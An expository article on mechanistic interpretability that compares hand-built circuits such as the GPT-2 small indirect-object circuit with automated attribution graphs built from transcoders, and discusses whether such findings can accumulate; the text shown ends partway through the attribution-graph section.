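# Automated attribution graphs and hand-built circuits: which lets findings about language models accumulate?

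## What is a circuit, and what would it take for findings about circuits to add up?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers that pass between the parts of a trained network and try to work out which parts produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. Much of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose how such a model is trained but don't specify the mechanisms it learns, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

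Interpretability researchers usually explain a model's behaviour by describing a circuit, which is a set of the model's internal parts, and the connections between them, that produces the behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the idea for image classifiers in *Zoom In*, and others soon applied it to language models. For years researchers worked out each circuit by hand, one task at a time. Since 2025, software has also been able to compute an attribution graph for any short prompt. The graph shows which internal features led to one output and how much each contributed. A result of either kind can be correct and still be of little use to other researchers if they can't connect it to their own results.

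### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions in the text by reading from the vector at one token and writing to the vector at another. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons.

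Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. After $\ell$ layers the stream holds

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k),$$

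where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and the other terms are what the attention heads and the MLP layer of each layer $k$ have added. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix and obtains the logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one head added directly to one logit. (Later layers may also react to what the head wrote, so the direct share is not the whole effect.)

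Elhage and colleagues used this to explain a small circuit in a model with two layers and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in the first layer copies information about the previous token into each position, so the position of C now carries information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to positions that carry this information about B. It therefore attends to C and raises C's logit. This second-layer head, known as an induction head, could not do this without the first-layer head.

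### Features, superposition and interventions

The 2021 analysis left out the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because its authors had made little progress in interpreting neurons. Olah and colleagues had already run into this difficulty in an image classifier, where a single neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and they make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one connection between them combines 25 connections between pairs of meanings, which nobody can examine separately.

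Superposition is one explanation of why neurons mix concepts. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore give each concept its own direction and store far more concepts than it has neurons, though the concepts would interfere with one another somewhat. The interference is small if few concepts are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a simple nonlinearity at its output did the same when the features were always active, but stored additional ones as the features became rarer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress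 in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis about why neurons in large language models mix concepts.

If concepts lie along directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. They train a second network on the model's internal activity. This network has many more units than the model has neurons, and a training penalty keeps most of the units inactive at any moment. The learned units are called features, and the full set from one training run is called a dictionary. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept that a person can name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic.

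A feature that is active whenever Texas comes up may still have no effect on what the model does next. To find out, researchers intervene by changing a feature or component inside the running model and observing what happens. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened too, while a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general hardly changed. When they instead suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Such tests measure an explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the model itself does.

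An intervention often supports a weaker claim than people draw from it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing the activity at some layer induces refusal, the experiment shows that a change there alters refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the experimenter has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.

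### What accumulation requires

Findings accumulate when researchers can compare, combine, correct and build on them. In 2020 Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to the fields that Thomas Kuhn described as lacking a paradigm, because its researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge the results. Six years later Barez and colleagues still listed standard evaluation among the things the field needs to become "a cumulative scientific discipline".

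Two hypothetical groups study how one model completes the sentence about Dallas. One group runs several hundred prompts about cities and capitals, removes attention heads one at a time, and reports that a head in layer 14 carries the identity of the state from the city's position to the end of the sentence. Without that head, accuracy falls from 90 to 40 per cent. The other group studies only the Dallas prompt and reports that a "Texas" feature supplies a third of the input to a "say Austin" feature. Both may well be right, and they may even have described two parts of the same computation. But the feature group's graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so no head appears in it as a node, and the head group never recorded which features its head carries. There is also no common measure for combining a fall in accuracy over hundreds of prompts with a share of one feature's input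 on one prompt. If someone later found the layer-14 head idle on the Dallas prompt, nobody could tell whether that counted against the "Texas" feature until someone removed the head and recorded the features in the same run.

Findings about circuits can add up only if researchers use the same units, the same names for what those units do, and comparable measurements. Researchers must also state each finding's scope and uncertainty, and there must be a way for one finding to contradict or extend another.

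Two studies share units when they can refer to the same part of a model. Attention heads are easy to share within one model, because the sixth head of the ninth layer is the same for everyone who downloads the model. Features are harder to share, because a feature exists only relative to a dictionary, and a second training run produces another dictionary. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have studied the same behaviour at the level of heads and MLP layers, of learned features, and of single neurons. Some of these differences are hard to see because, according to Joshi and colleagues, the words "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" for any subspace of a model's internal representations, meaningful or not, whereas Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure that predicts a concept and has a causal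 effect on its expression.

Even with shared units, researchers have to agree on what the units do. In the Dallas graph, some features respond to the word "capital". These drive other features, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", that push the model towards naming one. A researcher who labelled both groups "capitals" would merge a cause with its effect, and a search for that label across studies would return both kinds of feature. Joshi and colleagues also note that a description that correctly predicts when a feature will be active does not confirm the feature's causal role.

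Findings about circuits are also hard to compare when they rest on different measurements. The usual score for a circuit is the fraction of the model's performance that the circuit recovers by itself. A score of 0 matches the whole model's performance on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the decisive clue, and a score of 1 matches its performance on the intact prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) found that the score often falls outside this range on ordinary exam questions, and they proposed another that penalises overshooting and undershooting equally. For one circuit on one marketing question, the usual score was 2.15 and theirs was 0. A reader who saw these scores in separate papers would be unlikely to guess that they described the same circuit. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) add that measuring logits instead of probabilities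 can reverse the ranking of a model's important components.

Researchers often don't state the scope or uncertainty of their circuit findings. Most circuit analyses concern a single model, and often a single checkpoint (one saved moment in its training), as *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) observes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier tests in which a leading discovery method returned markedly different circuits when the experimenters paraphrased the prompts for the same behaviour. Even a circuit that scores well for faithfulness over a whole dataset can blend several mechanisms that the model uses on different examples, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows. Unless researchers say which inputs a finding covers and how much it might shift, later results on other inputs can't support it or count against it.

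Finally, findings must be specific enough to contradict each other, and readers must be able to see when they do. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave competing explanations of the same mechanism. It took a third study to establish that both were partly right and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare. After publishing their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues found that a software bug had made them compute the wrong quantity for how strongly pairs of heads interact. The corrected figure kept the main connection but showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction could be this exact because the original claim was about particular heads in a particular model and a quantity with a formula. Lan and colleagues want the field to keep a record of which claims rest on which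 experiments. They cite as a precedent a 2001 biology standard that sets out the minimum researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

### Two routes

Researchers find circuits in two ways. In the first, they define a task, build a dataset of prompts that exercise it, find one circuit, and interpret that circuit as the task's mechanism. The best-known example explains how a small model, GPT-2 Small, picks out the indirect object of a sentence. Software can help by scoring the connections between a model's attention heads and MLP layers, since even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections. The circuit still counts as hand-built because people choose the task and the experiments and decide what each part does. The result is a mechanism claim, a statement of how the model computes something over a whole class of inputs.

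The other route begins with a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues compute attribution graphs in a replacement model, where networks of features called transcoders replace the MLP layers. The same procedure can be run on any prompt, but each result concerns only that prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

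Even without a replacement model, a circuit found from one prompt can recover less of the original model's performance than one found from many. Wu and Barez searched directly in GPT-2 Small for circuits of up to 1,000 connections. On the indirect-object task, a circuit for the whole dataset recovered roughly 65 per cent of the model's performance, while circuits for individual prompts recovered less than half on average. They attribute the gap partly to noise, which averaging over many prompts reduces. A better search lessened the problem. In a larger model, 1.3 per cent of the connections recovered on average about 60 per cent of the performance on a multiple-choice exam question.

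Neither approach meets all five requirements, and they fall short on different ones. Researchers who build circuits by hand make general claims, but each team tends to choose its own units, names and scores. Attribution graphs computed with the same dictionary share their units and use the same measure for every connection. But each graph covers only one prompt, however many are made, and a person or a language model still has to name what the features do.

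## What does a hand-built circuit claim, and how far have such circuits added up?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They set out to explain how this model, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. Later researchers have repeated, extended and criticised their explanation, so it is a good case for seeing how much others can build on a hand-built circuit.

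### How Wang and colleagues found the circuit

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with first names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. Either name could come first. They measured performance by the logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

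They used activation patching to learn which heads the model relies on. This method runs the model on one prompt but replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. Here the other prompt had the same structure but three different names, so no name was repeated. If the logit difference falls when a head's output comes from the three-name prompt, the head was carrying information the model needs.

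Activation patching changes everything downstream of the head. It can't distinguish a head that raises Mary's logit itself from one that only affects where another head attends. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the three-name prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt and record every head's output.
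3. Run the original prompt again, with the chosen head's output taken from step 1 and all other heads fixed at their outputs from step 2. Record what now reaches a chosen target, such as the input that determines where a later head attends.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, give the target the input recorded in step 3, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

They started with the logits as the target and found the heads that write to them directly. Those heads became the next target, and so on back towards the start of the model. The search produced 26 heads in seven classes. (In "9.6", the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.)

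| Class | Heads | Role that Wang and colleagues attribute to them |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous token heads recorded |
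| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

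On this account, the heads together carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The roles rest on further experiments. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95 per cent of cases, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they substituted outputs from prompts in which they had changed the names, the order of the names, or both. The resulting logit difference was roughly

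$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T,$$

where $P$ is 1 if the heads carry the correct information about the position of the first "John" and −1 if that information is reversed. $T$ is 1 if they carry the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong one of the two. The S-inhibition heads therefore affect the answer mostly by passing on where the repeated name stood, and less by passing on which name it was.

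### What the claim says, and how it fared

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. They ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This removes the information about which name occurred twice but keeps what all such prompts share, including their grammar. Let $F(M)$ be the whole model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference after ablating everything outside the circuit $C$.

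They measure faithfulness as $|F(M) - F(C)|$, the gap between the model's score and the circuit's, which should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit alone scored 87 per cent of the model's 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still omit something the model keeps in reserve. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They therefore added a criterion of completeness: the circuit and the model should respond alike to damage. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit,

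$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. It was small when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when they chose $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. So the circuit is incomplete, and the sets that exposed this mixed heads from several classes, which gave little hint of what was missing.

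The last criterion, minimality, requires every head to have an effect once some suitable set of other heads has been removed. All 26 did, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit. But it diverged from the model much more than the full circuit did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Faithfulness alone would have given no reason to prefer the full circuit.

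The mechanism claim is that, on sentences from these templates, GPT-2 small uses these 26 heads to choose between the two names, with each head performing its step at a particular place in the sentence. The claim doesn't cover how the model predicts that a name should come next, since the ablation leaves that information in place. It also doesn't explain what the MLP layers do, although the model fails at the task without them.

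Because the claim covers a class of prompts, it yields predictions about new ones. If the model discards repeated names, it should do worse when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. It did worse, as predicted, but still ranked Mary above John in about 77 per cent of cases. An algorithm that discarded both names would have nothing left to output, so the model must be using something that the three steps leave out.

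Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on altered prompts in 2024 and, according to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), found that the model reused the circuit with additional connections into its heads. The same paper warns against presuming either reuse or failure in untested settings. Results from circuits that software finds are harder to interpret. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, one search kept 5 per cent of GPT-2's connections for ordinary two-person sentences. The resulting circuit's faithfulness was only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Because the circuit failed on its own prompts, its score on the others can't show much about how well the mechanism transfers.

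### What later studies built on it

If a model used a different mechanism for every task, a collection of circuits for all its tasks would be no easier to understand than the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested for reuse in GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family. They first found that it also contains the indirect-object circuit, with minor differences. They then used path patching on 1,000 prompts from a second task, Colored Objects, whose prompts list three objects with their colours and ask for the colour of one.

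When Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task, 25 of 32 heads (78 per cent) were common to both. Both tasks used one shared set of heads to detect the repeated word and another to copy the answer. Between these steps, the model used three heads that collect information about the object in question instead of the S-inhibition heads. Not every pair of tasks overlaps this much. Of two control tasks, the circuit for completing a range of years shared only 3 of its 18 components with the indirect-object circuit, and the one for naming capital cities shared 4 of 16.

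GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, though it always chose one of the three listed colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the three S-inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This isn't a usable repair, because it requires knowing which colours are wrong. The better evidence is that the mover heads further on in the model paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

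The overlap in individual heads shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for each task and found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Still, five of the ten indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on both tasks, four as movers and one as a negative mover.

Individual heads also gain and lose roles during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters from the Pythia family, which has public checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model continued to do the task.

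Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the indirect-object algorithm had survived such changes. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads assigned to it by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced it. After the circuit had formed, the ratios stayed stable, generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. The algorithm was similar in the larger models, although the 160-million-parameter model, unlike the others, had no duplicate token heads in its circuit. They studied only one model family and traced the algorithm only for this task. They think it quite possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show other trends.

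A list of heads therefore describes one model at one point in training, while the roles and their order carry over more widely. Recognising a role in a new model requires a test. Tigges and colleagues scored how closely each head behaved like a name mover, and also checked that ablating it hurt performance. Without such tests, giving heads in different models the same name can mislead. The negative heads in GPT-2 small mostly lower the correct name's logit and so hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues found that the negative head in GPT-2 medium instead lowers the wrong name's logit, and that it was the most important single head for the task. Tigges and colleagues found similarly helpful heads in Pythia.

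### Coarse units and shifting scores

A single attention head often has more than one function. Each S-inhibition head may pass on both a name and a position. Induction heads can help continue a repeated sequence, but in the indirect-object circuit their output points to an earlier position. MLP layers are even coarser units. The usual graph of GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers as its nodes, so each MLP node covers a whole layer of neurons. Tigges and colleagues restricted their analysis of roles to heads because what the relevant MLPs do in general is poorly understood.

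Scores are also hard to compare, because researchers ablate in different ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- what to put in place of the original values
- whether to treat token positions separately
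- whether to destroy the signal on an intact prompt or restore it on a corrupted one
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit. Scores were lower when they used outputs from individual three-name prompts instead of averages, or when they ablated at every token position, and much higher when they ablated connections instead of heads. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, which specifies both connections and token positions, had a median score well above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit typically preferred the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. They argue that Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less and chosen different connections if they had seen these scores.

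The order of averaging matters as well. The figure of 87 per cent comes from averaging the logit differences over all prompts and then taking the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives substantially higher scores, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) suggests that such outliers need not indicate a serious defect in the circuit, because they can come from dividing by a tiny number. If the whole model's logit difference between the two names is only 0.01 on some prompt, a circuit with a difference of 1 scores 10,000 per cent. But outliers don't account for all the spread that Miller and colleagues found, since scores for even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

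Some of these disagreements have no correct answer, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting heads to zero removes all the information they carry, so the circuit must include whatever leads the model to predict a name. Replacing their outputs with an average over three-name prompts preserves that information, so the circuit needs to include only the components that select between names. Because the two circuits make different claims, a difference between their scores isn't evidence against either.

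Even the size of a circuit depends on the faithfulness score a researcher requires. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares indirect-object circuits in an ordinary model and in one trained adversarially, on deliberately difficult inputs. The two circuits were the same size at 85 per cent faithfulness, but closer to full faithfulness the ordinary model's circuit was much larger. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models tend to have larger circuits, but they measured this only at 80 per cent faithfulness.

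### Automating the search

The experiments behind a hand-built circuit take a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides that work into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decide which units to divide the model into, and then patch repeatedly to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't depend on. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the third step.

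ACDC starts at the output and works back through the model. At each component it tries removing the incoming connections one at a time, by giving each the value it had on a corrupted prompt. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ what remains of it so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same without the connection on trial. ACDC deletes the connection for good if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

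$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the reduced model's output probabilities are from the full model's, averaged over the dataset. The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold leaves fewer connections.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and they covered all five component types in the known circuit. ACDC did less well on the indirect-object task, where it missed the negative heads unless the threshold was very low, because a search that keeps only what helps performance tends to drop parts that reduce it. Results also varied with the metric and, in one case, with the order in which ACDC tried the connections.

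ACDC also seemed to fail on two tiny transformers whose algorithms were known exactly. Miller and colleagues traced this to a mismatch in ablation methods. Conmy and colleagues had searched for circuits by replacing a connection's value with its value from another prompt, but checked the results against a circuit defined by setting values to zero. In one of the transformers, a connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, while taking its value from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. With matching ablations, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly.

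ACDC returns a set of connections with no account of what they do. Conmy and colleagues left researchers to propose and test a function for each part. Later search methods are much faster. The one Tigges and colleagues used estimates the importance of every connection from a fixed number of passes through the model, whatever the model's size. But most methods still need a new search for each behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes circuit discovery as "automated, but not amortised", and instead uses reinforcement learning to train a system to remove connections. A single trained system found faithful circuits for 12 behaviours and then for others outside its training without a new search for each, so skill at searching can accumulate.

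### Common tests and sparser models

Researchers can now compare such methods on a shared benchmark, *MIB* (2025), which its developers intend to keep extending. Its results support attribution methods, which include the fast search of Tigges and colleagues. They give less support to using sparse autoencoders, a common way of learning the kind of features described earlier, to locate variables that researchers already know to look for.

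Even on a common benchmark, a faithfulness score can favour the wrong circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests this by running each search method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts each time, and comparing circuits of equal size from the same method. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on new prompts. In those cases the search had already found the better circuit, but choosing by score would have meant rejecting it. Hand-built circuits are no safer. According to the review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour.

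Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which training forces most weights to zero, so that each part connects to few others. Across a set of simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predict text about equally well. The circuits could perform the tasks alone, and removing only them severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the remaining weights can be explained individually. That would ease the problem of coarse units, but the same analysis did not find this in dense models.

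Most existing findings concern dense models, so researchers need a way to connect sparse models to dense ones. The 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers proposes training a sparse model together with an existing dense one, using linear maps, or "bridges", that convert the internal state of one into that of the other. Researchers could then use a circuit in the sparse model to learn about the dense model, to the extent that the bridges preserve what the dense model computes.

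## How is an attribution graph computed?

Attribution graphs also rely on a sparse stand-in for a dense model, but this stand-in replaces only the MLP layers and leaves the attention heads in place. Researchers train it once per model. Software can then trace any short prompt through it without a dataset of similar prompts or a prior guess about the mechanism.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the core of this method in 2024, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a similar one for GPT-2 small. In March 2025 Ameisen and colleagues added features that write to several layers, nodes for the stand-in's errors, and a pruning rule based on the whole graph. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

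### Training the transcoder

Effects are hard to trace through an MLP layer because its nonlinear function makes the effect of one input depend on all the others. A transcoder is a network that learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. A sparse autoencoder instead reconstructs activations from themselves, so it shows what the model represents at one point but not how an MLP got from its input to its output.

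A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature responds to the stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

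JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\right),$$

where $y^\ell$ is the MLP's true output and $i$ runs over the features of layer $\ell$. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active. It includes the length of the decoder vectors, since otherwise the network could escape it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders.

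The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7 per cent. This stage takes most of the compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

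Cross-layer features make graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder had only features in layer 1. The average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph omits. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism.

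Per-layer transcoders take less compute to train and remain in wide use. In a 2025 report by researchers from five organisations, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones in tests on GPT-2, even with equal numbers of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic. They also report that a lower reconstruction error doesn't always give a better graph. Adding a direct linear connection from a transcoder's input to its output reduced the error, but the graphs didn't capture more of the computation.

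Researchers can also build the graph from the MLP's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues set weak neuron activations to zero and found the result clearly worse than either kind of transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), however, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, in some versions with learned corrections, and every version stayed closer to the original model's output probabilities than transcoders did. The two studies selected neurons differently, and close agreement on outputs doesn't make a neuron easy to label, so neither result settles which unit is best for graphs.

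### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

A replacement model is the original model with each MLP's output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction of it. Each reconstruction is slightly off, and the errors compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer model on prompts where it predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The best replacement model predicted the same token on half of these prompts.

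A graph of a model that often gives a different answer would be a poor guide to the original. For each prompt, the software therefore builds a local replacement model:

1. It runs the original model on the prompt and records every MLP output, every attention pattern (how much each head attends from one token to another) and every normalisation denominator (the number by which a layer divides the residual stream before using it).
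2. It computes which transcoder features are active and subtracts the reconstruction from each true MLP output. The difference is an error term, with one vector for each layer and token position.
3. It replaces each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction plus the error term, and holds the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

On this prompt, the local replacement model exactly matches the original model's internal activations and output. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, since the approximation agrees with the curve there but drifts away from it farther off. Researchers need interventions to find out whether the two models' mechanisms agree.

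### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model, with four kinds of node:

- an embedding node for each token of the prompt
- a feature node for each active feature at each token position
- an error node for each error term
- an output node for each candidate next token

By default, the open-source library circuit-tracer includes the most likely next tokens until they make up 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that users can also trace back from the difference between two logits, the measure Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead traces back from the score of a probe, a simple linear test for whether a concept is present in the residual stream.

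Inactive features have no nodes in the graph, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku, for instance, has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. This suppression helps explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but a standard graph of that prompt omits the suppressed features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

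An edge runs from a source node $s$ to a later target node $t$ and has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. For two features, the weight is

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; W_{enc,t}.$$

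The sum covers the layers before the target's layer to which the source writes. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ carries a vector from the source's token position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer, adding up every route through attention heads and the residual stream. The residual stream leaves the vector unchanged. A head multiplies it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, and by how much the head attends from the target position to the source position. The edge's value therefore depends on how closely the resulting vector lines up with the target's encoder. Influence that passes through another feature appears in the graph as a path of several edges, not as part of this edge.

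With attention and normalisation frozen, each of these steps is linear, so the target's input before its threshold is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

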